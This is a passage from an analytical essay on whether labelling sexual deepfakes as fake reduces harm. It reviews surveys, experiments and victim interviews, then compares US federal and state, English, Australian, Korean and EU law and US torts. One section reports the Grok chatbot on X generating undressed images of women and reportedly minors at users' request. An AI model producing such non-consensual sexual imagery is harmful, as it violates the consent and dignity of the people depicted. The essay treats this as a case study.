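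In the mildest scenario with a sexual act, in which a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, 82 per cent of respondents found making it unacceptable. No other sexual scenario had a lower figure. When a partner made a video for entertainment that showed the respondent playing a sport, only 32 per cent objected. Both videos would be equally fabricated, and the person shown would have agreed to neither, so the sexual content raised objections from a minority to a large majority.

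Of the 154 people who judged a sexual deepfake made by a partner, 116 thought it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate pictures by agreement, but none thought the deepfake totally acceptable. This suggests that sexual content alone was not the problem. The respondents' explanations fit this pattern, since those who rejected a video most often cited lack of consent. Those who accepted one most often said it did no harm, so the two groups were, to some extent, applying different tests.

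The maker's purpose also affected respondents' judgments. They were generally more tolerant of a video made for sexual pleasure than of one made to hurt them, but some found a sport video made for sexual pleasure "creepy", although nothing in it was sexual. Once the maker shared a video, a sexual motive was no more acceptable than a malicious one. People may regard a private sexual purpose as a partial excuse that stops applying when others can watch.

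Kirkpatrick described a stalemate over private fakes, and most respondents sided with those who think such a fake is wrong. A few disagreed. One made almost the same comparison as Öhman, saying that nobody can stop a stranger from fantasising, writing the fantasy down or drawing it. Another accepted a partner's deepfake "as long as it doesn't get shared". A survey can't establish whether the majority is right. It also can't fully reproduce Öhman's example, because a respondent who has just read about the video may worry about leaks even when told that she will never know.

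People objected far less to seeking out such videos than to making or sharing them. In the typical scenario, about 90 per cent of respondents objected to making the video and 94 per cent to sharing it, but only 53 per cent to seeking it out. Umbach and colleagues likewise found that viewing was the act people least wanted to criminalise. The woman in a labelled fake complains largely about strangers looking at her, and the public takes that part of her complaint least seriously.

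There is also direct evidence that onlookers' opinions are a poor guide to injury. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) varied the race and gender of deepfake victims in an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Participants rated male victims as less harmed than female victims, and Black women as less harmed than white or Asian women. Men may suffer less on average, but it is hard to see why the same abuse would hurt a Black woman less. The ratings probably reflected the participants' own prejudices, which an effect-based rule would reproduce if it estimated harm from public opinion.

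### What labels do to belief

The most obvious purpose of a label is to stop people believing the picture. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. The images' subjects included religious leaders, celebrities and politicians. Some participants saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several labels. They said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task as a distraction, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

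The experiments compared labels about process, which explain how someone made an image, with labels about "harm", which here meant the risk of misleading viewers. Both kinds of label serve a truth-based rule, and neither covers the image's effect on the person in it.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated using AI | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | October 2023 | −0.27 |
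| "False", reviewed by fact-checkers | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | December 2023 | −0.34 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | December 2023 | −0.28 |

Every label reduced belief, but not by much. The average fall was 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A fall of 0.21 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 42nd percentile. The plain AI label was the weakest in the table. Unfortunately, many labelling policies cover all AI content, misleading or not, and so tend to use plain wording about how it was made.

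Labels that said only that an image was AI-generated also had little effect on whether people said they would share it, like it or reply. This may matter more to the person shown than whether viewers believe the image is real. If part of her injury comes from the number of people who see a sexual picture, a label that barely changes how widely it circulates gives her little protection, even if everyone believes the label. However, the experiments measured stated intentions and used news-style images, so they are only suggestive about sexual ones. If anything, a label seems likely to discourage sharing less for sexual images, since most sexual deepfakes, as Williams observed, are already openly fake.

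### Beliefs that outlast the warning

Story and Jenkins worried that a deepfake is vivid enough to affect how viewers see someone even when they know it is invented. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments that support this concern. Participants watched a deepfake in which a person appeared to admit guilt. Some first read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The warning reduced the video's influence but didn't remove it. Even participants who said they believed the warning, and knew the confession was fake, were swayed towards thinking the person guilty.

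The result held for two videos, one about a serious crime and the other about a trivial moral lapse. The reason isn't obvious. Viewers may find it hard to disregard what they have seen and heard. They may also infer, somewhat plausibly, that people don't usually fake confessions by someone who is above suspicion. In either case, the label has failed to protect the person shown from harm, even though viewers understood and accepted it.

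A more general warning, that deepfakes exist, did not make participants more likely to think this particular video was fake, but it did lower their judgements of guilt. Perhaps it made them warier of drawing any conclusion from a video. If so, warnings work partly by spreading general distrust. That helps a person falsely incriminated by a fake, but it also helps a guilty person who wants to dismiss a genuine recording, which was Rini's concern about recordings as a backstop.

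Another possible remedy is to give viewers more reasons for doubt. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested this with a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing someone. Before the video, some participants heard a voiceover that undermined the witness's credibility and others heard one that supported it, with or without a warning that the footage was fake. Attacking the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

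Other evidence suggests that explaining a deepfake afterwards can undo its effects. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people. The videos planted false memories and in some cases cut the stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But a personal explanation from the people who ran the study is a much stronger remedy than a line of text under a post. A sample of 300 could also miss a small lasting effect.

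Fact-checks seem to protect the person shown only partly. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted. Standard fact-checks did not undo all the damage.

The videos in the Average Joe study were not consistently more effective at creating false memories than the same story told in plain text. Some of the reputational harm people attribute to deepfakes may therefore come from the accusation itself. A rule that required labels on synthetic video but ignored invented text would not address much of that harm.

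All these experiments test whether viewers think worse of somebody for something that person supposedly did. A labelled nude may do a different kind of damage, because a man who knows that his colleague never posed for it can still imagine her naked when he sees her at work. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that people often keep their first emotional response to a fake after learning the truth, so exposing it may not restore the victim's standing. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) found that others were more likely to blame, judge and punish women over such content, even when they knew it was fake. But the women's main fear was that a deepfake would spread quickly and pass as credible evidence, so being believed was still the worse prospect for them.

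### What victims describe

The best evidence on injury comes from the people shown. For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian adults about sexual fakes of them that someone had made, shared, or threatened to make or share. They also interviewed ten adults who had done such things to others. The interviews took place in June 2024, and the names below are pseudonyms.

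Some of the harm the victims described depended on other people thinking the picture was real. Someone put fake sexual images of Taylor on a fake OnlyFans page, and one of her managers followed it. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side job. Ashanti dreaded having to explain a picture to an employer who ran a background check. She also feared that men might pursue her because they thought she was sexually available. A label would have prevented much of this if it had stayed on the picture and people had believed it.

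Victims also described having to prove that a picture was fake, which Flynn and colleagues identify as a harm that genuine pictures don't cause. Stella did not want to explain herself to a male police officer and asked, "How do I prove that's not me?" Emilia had to sort it out while nobody around her knew that the photo was fake. This is close to what Rini and Cohen call illocutionary harm, in which a fake forces its target to speak. Truth matters a great deal to a victim in this position, and a reliable way of marking fakes would help her.

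A label can't protect the person shown if the abuser decides whether to attach it. The man who targeted Stella sent her the pictures himself, told her that they showed her, and said that no one else would know whether they did. His power over her depended on the pictures looking real. Labels that are left to the maker protect people mainly from makers who are willing to be honest. If a platform or AI company had added a label that was hard for others to remove, it might have weakened his threat.

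Other injuries had little to do with whether anyone believed the pictures were real. Poppy felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Kim, who lived in a small town, was embarrassed that her mother saw what was going round. Several victims stopped posting photographs or withdrew from social life, and they worried about copies they could never be sure of deleting. A woman can feel all of this about a picture that everyone knows is fake. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) likewise write in a policy briefing that, for many victims, the making of a deepfake feels like an assault and the imagery feels real although AI made it. The briefing is partly advocacy, since it argues that creation itself is harmful, but the interviews support it on this point.

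A study of fifteen volunteers can't show how common these experiences are. Because it didn't compare labelled with unlabelled fakes, it also can't show how much a label would have helped Poppy or Kim. But it is strong evidence against the claim that labels remove all the harm, and it also suggests that truth matters to victims.

The makers tended to play down what they had done. One called it "just a bit of banter" and said that nobody would get hurt. Another had not expected the pictures to get back to the woman. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, note that people minimise this abuse because the image is fake, and that the same argument was once used to justify leaving deepfakes out of the intimate image laws of England and Wales. A visible label might make the excuse easier, since a man who has written "fake" on a picture can tell himself that he has been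 honest about it. That effect is a guess for now, but the risk is worth taking seriously even without an experiment to show it.

### Grok on X

In December 2025 and January 2026, X users had Grok undress women in photographs. Many made the request in a public reply, where anyone could see the original photograph, the instruction to change it and the result. The thread showed that the image had been altered, as a label would. Few readers can have thought that the woman had posed this way, but users kept making the requests.

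Flynn and colleagues cite research on users' exchanges with Grok that found widespread requests to remove or alter clothing in pictures of private individuals and minors as well as celebrities. Officials in France and India announced investigations into X and called the images manifestly illegal.

The episode is strongest as field evidence of what users wanted. Openly fake images did not put them off, which fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that an AI label barely changes people's willingness to engage with a post. The episode is weaker evidence of harm to the women, because counts of images or requests don't measure what happened to them. Publicity may even have made things worse for some of them, since a request to undress a woman was itself a public insult that she could read.

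*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner found consent violations in the sexualised deepfakes that Grok generated. A label on every picture saying that Grok made it would not have supplied the missing consent.

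## How do intimate image laws treat real and fake pictures?

Labeling a nude picture "fake" protects its maker from liability in some places but not in others. Some laws restrict a fabricated picture only if viewers could mistake it for a real one. Others depend on what the picture shows, how it was made, or whether the person in it consented. US federal law combines several of these conditions and uses a slightly different set for real photographs.

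### What US prosecutors must prove

The TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate pictures of people online against their wishes. For pictures of adults, it has separate offences for genuine images and "digital forgeries". Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, as the Congressional Research Service report *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the Act passed the House by 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, and it leaves state laws in force.

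| Element | Genuine picture | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The defendant knowingly published it online | Same |
| Person shown | An identifiable adult | Same |
| Appearance | No condition | A reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture |
| Privacy or consent | The defendant knew, or should have known, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy when he made or obtained it | She did not consent to publication |
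| Earlier exposure | She had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting | Same |
| Public concern | What it shows is not a matter of public concern | Same |
| Harm | The defendant intended harm, or publication caused it | Same |
| Maximum prison term | Two years | Two years |

The Act defines "intimate" the same way for real and fake pictures. Congress took the definition from a 2022 law, which covers sexual conduct and uncovered genitals, anuses and female nipples. The Act therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, no matter how realistic it is or how much she objects to it.

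Apart from appearance, the two offences differ only over privacy and consent. The privacy condition suits the case of a former partner who posts a nude photograph, because he knew the woman had sent it to him in confidence. It is harder to apply to a stranger who runs a publicly visible holiday photo through an undressing app. He made the nude alone at his computer, so it is hard to say when she expected privacy. The original bill, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), still applied the privacy condition to both kinds of picture. In the final version, Congress wrote a separate offence for forgeries and made the woman's consent the test instead.

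Consent also matters for genuine photographs, though less directly. Under the Act, agreeing to the creation of a picture or sending it to somebody does not count as agreeing to its publication. A former partner therefore cannot argue that the person pictured gave up her privacy by sending the photograph.

The condition about earlier exposure is hard to apply to Kirkpatrick's case of the pornographic actor whose face someone swaps onto a body double. A defendant could argue that the actor had already exposed, in a commercial setting, everything the fake shows. A prosecutor could reply that the body in the fake isn't the actor's. The Act's wording doesn't settle which of them is right.

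The harm element is the part of the Act that is most clearly effect-based. Harm includes psychological, financial and reputational damage, and prosecutors can prove either that the defendant intended it or that it happened. The second option closes the gap that Williams saw in Virginia's law, because a man who pleads admiration has no defence if the woman suffered. But somebody then has to prove that she suffered, which will usually mean asking her to testify. If she hasn't yet found out about the picture, there may be nothing to prove. (A woman who only wants a platform to take the picture down within the Act's 48-hour limit doesn't have to show harm.)

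The Act does not cover the private fake of a colleague because its maker never publishes it. It is less clear whether the Act applies if he sends it to one friend. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service points out that a court could follow the dictionary and require some release to the public. One federal court has treated direct messages as publishing under another part of the same statute, although the appeals court decided that case on different grounds.

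The Act punishes real pictures more heavily than fake ones only when the offense is a threat. Threatening to publish an intimate picture of an adult in order to extort, coerce, intimidate or distress carries up to two years in prison if the picture is real and up to 18 months if it is fake. Congress gave no reason in the text for the difference. The person threatened may not know which kind of picture the other person has, or whether they have one at all.

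James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, used both real and fake pictures. He sent a former girlfriend genuine nude pictures of her and AI-made videos of her having sex with various men, including her father, as Beck recounts in *Fake Images and Real Victims*. He also uploaded fakes of her and her mother to a pornographic website. She could tell that something was wrong with the videos he sent her, which looked glossy and mismatched and gave her a body unlike her own. The case could have tested the rule that a forgery must pass for real, but Strahler pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide what a reasonable person would have seen. He received a 15-year sentence in September 2026, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That sentence is a poor measure of the Act's penalties, because he had also admitted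 cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the forgery charge alone carried at most two years.

### What makes a picture a forgery

Congress defines a digital forgery as an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person, viewing it "as a whole", would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Lawyers have no settled name for the requirement that a picture look authentic to a reasonable person, but it can be called a "realism test".

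The test comes close to a truth-based rule inside a law that otherwise depends on consent and harm, but the definition doesn't require the picture to be false. Suppose the former partner uses software to sharpen the genuine nude before he posts it. The result is a modified picture that is indistinguishable from an authentic one, so on a literal reading it is a "forgery" of something that really happened. This matters little in practice, since he would be guilty of the other offence anyway and face the same maximum sentence. But Congress still wrote a rule about how pictures look, which is only one of the things that "truth" can mean.

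If the injury comes from exposure without consent, the reasonable-person test for computer-made pictures needs some other justification. According to Ripon Advance's *New bill from Salazar, Pfluger, Buchanan takes aim at revenge porn*, the sponsors wrote in their summary of the 2024 bill that the test was there to make the law conform to First Amendment case law. The test also keeps drawings, cartoons and crude collages out of the criminal courts.

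### The DEFIANCE Act and its sentence about labels

A second federal proposal, the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, explicitly addresses labels and would let people sue over sexual fakes of themselves. Americans have been able to sue in federal court over genuine intimate pictures since 2022, but courts have not settled whether they can also sue over fabricated ones.

The bill keeps a realism test almost identical to the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A picture that meets the bill's definition is a forgery "regardless of whether a label", any accompanying information or the setting indicates that it is not authentic. Someone who prints "fake" across a forged nude could therefore still have to pay. An obvious cartoon would not count, with or without a label, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph.

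Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill also requires a forgery to falsely represent either the person or the conduct or content that makes the picture intimate. A genuine nude that had only been sharpened wouldn't count as a forgery, but the woman in it could sue under the part of the bill that covers genuine pictures.

She would not have to prove any particular injury either. If the defendant disclosed a forgery knowing she hadn't consented, or recklessly ignoring that possibility, she could claim a fixed $150,000. The sum rises to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The bill also covers people who make or possess a forgery intending to disclose it, and those who ask for one and receive it.

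A separate provision comes close to covering the private fake. A person who makes a forgery without meaning to share it is liable only if he also knew, or recklessly ignored, that making it had harmed the woman or was reasonably likely to. The man with the fake of his colleague might argue that he took every care to keep her from finding out, but by the time a court heard this, she would have found out, and his confidence in his secrecy would look misplaced.

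The Senate found that the harms to the people shown "are not mitigated through labels". That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Some of the victims interviewed by Flynn and colleagues suffered because a manager or a police officer might think the picture was real, and a good label would have helped them. The Senate could have justified the provision with the more careful claim that a label leaves much of the harm in place.

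The DEFIANCE Act is not yet law. The Senate passed an earlier version in July 2024, but it stalled in the House (The Washington Times, 2026). The Senate passed the present version unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok's pictures on X (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). In June 2026, wtfvote.us's bill-tracking page, *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, still listed it as "held at the desk", meaning that the House had received it but had not sent it to a committee.

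### Does a missing sentence create a disclaimer defence?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no sentence about labels. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, argues that it therefore probably allows a disclaimer defence, a rule under which content is lawful, or less restricted, if it carries a notice that it isn't real. The argument runs as follows:

1. The DEFIANCE bill came first, and it covered fakes regardless of their labels.
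2. The TAKE IT DOWN bill copied its definition in full, except for the sentence about labels.
3. Legislators who copy a definition and drop one sentence probably don't want what that sentence does.
4. A clear label can therefore take a fake outside the Act.

The DEFIANCE bill printed in the Congressional Record (2024) that January already covered fake pictures even if they were labelled as fake. The TAKE IT DOWN bill that senators introduced in June 2024 had a different definition. It used the word "deepfake" and covered a fabricated picture only if a reasonable person "would believe the individual is actually depicted". The definition in the final Act matches the July 2024 DEFIANCE text word for word, except that it omits the sentence on labels, so it was copied after the TAKE IT DOWN bill was introduced. LegiScan's *US SB4569* shows that a Senate committee ordered a replacement text for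 that bill on 31 July 2024, eight days after the Senate passed DEFIANCE, and the definition probably changed then.

This correction helps Mohlin in one way. The drafters seem to have replaced their own definition with one that had just passed the Senate, so they very likely saw the sentence on labels before leaving it out. It had become a separate subparagraph by then, which made it easy to drop.

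The original bill's test, however, was what a reasonable person would *believe*, and a "fake" label obviously affects belief. The final Act's test is whether the picture is *indistinguishable* from an authentic one, which sounds more like a question about how it looks. If Congress had wanted labels to matter, the original wording would have served that purpose better.

The third step is the weakest. Judges sometimes infer meaning from words that legislators struck from a bill, but these words come from a different bill, about civil claims, that has never become law. The sentence may also have been a clarification. Under it, a picture "described in" the realism test is a forgery regardless of its label, which makes sense only if a labelled picture can pass that test. The senators who drafted it apparently thought that "indistinguishable" referred to the image and wanted to stop anyone from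 arguing otherwise. If so, leaving the sentence out doesn't reverse the rule. Drafters can also drop a sentence for many other reasons, including fear of a constitutional challenge.

The official explanation of the Act does not settle the matter. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Report 119-82* (2025) describes the bill section by section without mentioning labels. It says that forgeries harm the people in them even though they are "not authentic", and lists humiliation, depression and suicide as harms. This suggests that the committee did not see deception as the main harm. But "not authentic" also describes unlabelled fakes, and the committee may never have considered labelled ones.

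In June 2026 the Justice Department used the Act to seize CFake.com and a related domain, which hosted sexual fakes of politicians, royalty, journalists and entertainers. The site's front page described its contents as digitally retouched and altered photos of well-known people, according to the affidavit summarised in TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Prosecutors still called the pictures digital forgeries and obtained their warrants, so admitting that its pictures are fake evidently does not protect a site from seizure. However, a judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant and normally hears only the government's side. The notice was also on the front page, where it is easier to ignore than one stamped on the picture itself.

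That last difference may matter more than the missing sentence. A caption under a picture, or a notice elsewhere on the site, is not part of the picture, so it has little bearing on whether the picture is indistinguishable from an authentic one. But a large watermark is part of the picture, which a reasonable person has to view "as a whole". A defendant could argue that authentic photographs don't have "AI-generated" written across them. He could also appeal to the rule of lenity, which says that courts should resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Mohlin's conclusion may therefore be right about watermarks, though her argument from the omitted sentence is not the best reason for it.

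### What state laws turn on

State legislatures have tried most of the possible definitions. Mohlin lists 22 states with criminal laws on fabricated intimate pictures, without claiming the list is complete, and groups the laws by the criteria they use.

California's law applies if the picture would cause a reasonable person to believe it is an authentic image of the person shown. South Dakota's wording is nearly the same but adds "mistakenly". Louisiana's test is also whether a recording would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable observer. Louisiana has the plainest disclaimer defence in Mohlin's survey, exempting any material with a clear disclosure, visible throughout, from which a reasonable person would understand that the event was not real.

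Florida lists three things that a fake might show: another person's nude body presented as the victim's, a computer-generated nude body presented as the victim's, or sexual conduct the victim did not engage in. Minnesota's list is nearly the same. Florida also specifies that a disclaimer is no defence, and in 2025 it extended its law from distributing such pictures to generating them. Florida's list also covers a film that presents a body double's nude body as the actor's.

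Some laws define fake images by the technique used to make them. Indiana's covers explicit images that someone has created or modified with a computer program, AI or another digital editing tool, and North Carolina's definition is similar. Neither requires the picture to look real. As an example of what could go wrong, Mohlin cites a David Levine cartoon, printed in *The Nation* in 1984, that shows Henry Kissinger having sex with a figure whose head is a globe. Mohlin argues that Indiana's definition would have covered the cartoon if Levine had drawn it on a computer.

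Virginia and Iowa require that someone used the victim's own image to make the fake. An undressing app meets this requirement because it starts from the victim's photograph. A user who types a celebrity's name into an image generator supplies no photograph, so a prosecutor would presumably have to argue that the pictures of her used to train the system were enough. New York's definition instead requires the maker to have used pictures of someone else or computer-generated ones.

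Definitions tied to technique or source material tend to become outdated. Delaware's definition mentions generative adversarial networks, a method of making deepfakes in which one program produces images and another classifies them as real or fake. Developers have since largely moved to other methods. The law adds "or other digital technology", but Mohlin warns that a court might read those words to mean only technology of the same type, and so let off someone who made the fake by hand in Photoshop.

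Mohlin's explanation for the belief tests is persuasive. Several states passed laws on election deepfakes and sexual ones at around the same time, and some used almost the same wording for both, as California did in its elections and penal codes. The test makes sense for elections, because a fake that fools nobody can't mislead voters, but it is the wrong test for sexual pictures. In January 2024, AI-made sexual pictures of Taylor Swift in highly implausible settings drew more than 45 million views on X. It seems unlikely that many of those viewers were deceived, or that she would have minded much less if all of them had known the pictures were fake.

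Mohlin therefore recommends a definition based on the result, like Florida's, with an express ban on disclaimer defences. That definition still requires the picture to depict the person "realistically". The two positions are consistent, because a statute can use realism either to measure whether viewers are likely to be deceived or to separate photographic pictures from drawings, and Mohlin rejects the first use and keeps the second. The second use needs its own defence. Mohlin says that Kissinger might have felt criticised or offended, whereas victims of sexual fakes suffer exploitation and invasion of privacy. But Kissinger was a powerful man and the drawing attacked his foreign policy. A skilful obscene drawing of an ordinary woman, passed around her office, could humiliate her as badly as a photographic fake. Excluding all drawings protects satire but leaves her without this remedy.

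### One watermarked picture under eight definitions

Suppose a stranger makes a realistic AI nude of a woman who is not a public figure. He permanently stamps "AI-generated" across it and posts it on a public forum. She never agreed to this, and she is badly distressed when she finds out. The table shows whether this picture and a digital version of the Kissinger cartoon meet the definitions in federal and state law, assuming that prosecutors or plaintiffs can prove everything else.

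| Law | What its definition turns on | Watermarked nude | Digital cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture, viewed as a whole | Uncertain | Not covered |
| DEFIANCE bill | The same, but ignoring labels | Covered, if it becomes law | Not covered |
| Louisiana | Appears authentic, with no clear disclosure | Not covered | Not covered |
| California, South Dakota | A reasonable person would believe it | Probably not covered | Not covered |
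| Florida | What it realistically shows; disclaimers are no defence | Covered | Not covered |
| Minnesota | What it realistically shows | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Indiana | Made or altered with software | Covered | Covered, as Mohlin reads it |

The woman and her distress are the same in every row. California and Louisiana would not penalize the stranger because he was honest about how he made the picture. Only Indiana's law covers the cartoon as well as the nude. The Florida law and the DEFIANCE bill come closest to what most people would probably want, because both depend on whether the picture looks photographic, regardless of what anyone writes on it.

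A disclaimer defence becomes harder to justify as image generators begin to mark their output automatically. The stranger in the example chose to add the watermark. If his software had added it for him, he would benefit under a belief test from a precaution he didn't take. The test might also shift blame oddly, because a second man who cropped out the mark and reposted the picture in Louisiana could be guilty of a crime while the person who made it was not.

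### Countries that ask mainly about consent

England and Wales once left fakes out of their intimate image laws but now cover them at more stages than US federal law does. Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which Parliament added in 2023, makes it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. Prosecutors must prove that the person shown did not consent and that the defendant did not reasonably believe otherwise, but they don't have to prove harm. A defendant who meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or who wanted sexual gratification, commits a more serious offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

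Since February 2026 the same Act has also made it an offence to create such a picture of an adult, or to ask for one, without consent. These offences, in sections 66E and 66F, cover any "purported intimate image", which must appear to be or include a photograph or film of the person, but not be only a photograph or film of the person. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of his colleague commits the first offence even if he shows it to nobody, and a man who asks an online forum to make one commits the second as soon as he asks. Either has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse.

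The words "appears to be" set a mild realism test. The image must look like a photograph, but nobody has to believe it is real. A picture stamped "AI-generated" still looks like a photograph with words on it, so the Act probably covers the watermarked nude, although it has no counterpart to Florida's sentence on disclaimers. The Act does not cover a painting that looks like a painting. Kirkpatrick drew roughly the same line between depicting people and simulating them, with the same awkward result for lifelike nude paintings.

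Australian federal law treats real and fake images almost identically. Section 474.17A of the Criminal Code, which dates from 2024, makes it an offence to send sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, another adult if the sender knows that person doesn't consent or is reckless about it. The offence applies whether the material is unaltered or was created or altered using technology. The former partner and the stranger would face the same charge, with a maximum sentence of six years. A watermark would make no difference, and prosecutors wouldn't need to show that either man caused harm.

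The Australian law has no separate test for fakes, so it protects legitimate uses through exceptions. It exempts material sent for purposes such as law enforcement and court proceedings, and material that a reasonable person would find acceptable to send, given the content, the circumstances and the effect on the privacy of the person depicted. An explicit political cartoon would have to rely on the reasonable-person exception, which is more flexible than a realism test, but a cartoonist can't know in advance how a court will apply it. The section covers only sending, so it doesn't apply to a fake that is kept private. Someone who sends material they also made or altered can face seven years in prison under an aggravated offence.

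South Korea goes furthest, punishing viewers as well as makers. Its special law on sexual crimes covers genuine pictures in Article 14 and fakes in Article 14-2. Article 14-2 dates from 2020 and at first punished making a fake only if the maker intended to distribute it. In October 2024 the legislature removed that condition, so a person who makes a fake and keeps it private can now go to prison for up to seven years. The same amendment made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch sexual fakes, with a maximum sentence of three years. Article 14 already had comparable rules for genuine footage that was illegally filmed or shared.

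The Korean offence of making a fake covers editing or synthesising someone's face, body or voice against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. It applies whether or not viewers would be fooled, so labelling the picture as fake wouldn't protect the maker. Punishing viewers addresses the woman's complaint that strangers are looking at her, though survey respondents took viewing less seriously than making or sharing. Another drawback is that proving someone watched a video at home usually means searching his devices.

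### The EU's ban on systems

All these laws apply to people who make, share or view a particular picture. The EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 applies to AI systems, so it does not cover the former partner's photograph. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to publish genuine or manipulated intimate material without consent, but only where doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

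The ban combines two conditions that appear in the other laws, realism (which leaves out cartoons) and the lack of explicit consent. It doesn't require deception. A company that let users make nude images of strangers and stamped every result "AI-generated" would meet its separate duty under the AI Act to label deepfakes, but it would still be offering a system that produces realistic nudes of people who never agreed to them. Viewers would know the pictures were AI-generated, but it is hard to see how the label could count as one of the safeguards that providers of general-purpose systems need.

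Consent is harder to check when generating an image than in a criminal trial. A court can hear from the woman in the picture afterwards, but an image generator has only the uploaded photograph and the user's text. A provider could try to verify that the user is the person in the photograph, but that would still not show that she agreed to this particular picture. The simplest way to comply is to refuse all realistic intimate images of identifiable people, including the few whose subjects consent.

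## When does the law require falsehood?

Most statutes on sexual fakes are only a few years old, but people have been able to sue over damaging words and pictures for much longer through torts, which are civil wrongs for which the injured person can claim compensation. The most relevant American torts are defamation, false light and public disclosure of private facts. Defamation and false light require something false, while the private-facts tort covers true information.

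### What each tort requires

A defamation claim requires a damaging false statement of fact, and the person suing must also show that the speaker was at fault. For a private individual, carelessness is usually enough. A politician or celebrity must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, whether or not they acted out of spite. The US Supreme Court set this rule in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) so that honest mistakes would not ruin people who criticise officials.

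The tort of false light covers false impressions that are highly offensive but not necessarily damaging to a reputation. In 1955 Life magazine presented a violent play about a hostage-taking as the story of the Hill family, whose captors had treated them politely. The article gave readers no reason to think worse of the Hills, but they sued over its false account of what had happened to them, and Time, Inc. v. Hill (1967) became a standard example of false light. Several states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise the tort because it overlaps with defamation and adds to the legal risk of speaking.

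Public disclosure of private facts applies when someone publicises a matter from another person's private life, the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the public has no legitimate concern with the matter. In Lake v. Wal-Mart (1998), two women had left holiday film at a shop for developing. One photograph showed them naked in a shower, and they alleged that an employee had passed copies around. Minnesota's Supreme Court allowed the private-facts claim even though nobody had lied about them. In the same decision, it refused to recognise false light.

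| | Defamation | False light | Public disclosure of private facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it be false? | Yes, a false statement of fact | Yes, a false impression | No |
| Who must receive it? | One other person | The public at large | The public at large |
| Former partner posts a genuine nude | Usually no claim | Usually no claim | Strong claim |
| Stranger posts an AI nude as real | Strong claim | Strong claim, where recognised | Disputed |
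| Stranger posts an AI nude marked "fake" | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The former partner could still defame the woman by adding a false caption, such as one advertising her as a prostitute. The labelled fake is the hardest case because it seems to fit neither defamation nor disclosure of private facts. Readers of the label don't believe that she posed, and the naked body isn't hers, so it is hard to identify either a false statement or a private fact.

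### Do intimate fakes belong under defamation or privacy?

George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, argues that defamation covers even the labelled fake. The argument has four steps:

1. A photorealistic sexual video of a woman purports to reveal something about her private sex life.
2. What it purports to reveal is false, so the video is a false statement of fact.
3. A label, or a viewer's own knowledge that the video is synthetic, concerns only how someone made it. It doesn't change what the video shows.
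4. Knowing that the video is fake therefore does little to undo the damage to her reputation, and her claim survives.

George also answers the problem of actual malice. Actual malice depends on what the speaker knew about the truth, not on whether the speaker meant harm. A man who makes a sexual deepfake knows that the event never happened, so saying he meant it as a joke or a compliment doesn't help him.

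Other writers cited by George think a label would easily defeat a defamation claim. Jessica Ice, writing about political deepfakes, says that any indication of fakery, in the video or on the page around it, would shield a good-faith maker. Aasha Shaik says that makers of sexual deepfakes could put "fake" in the title, and adds that the real complaint is about consent, which defamation doesn't address.

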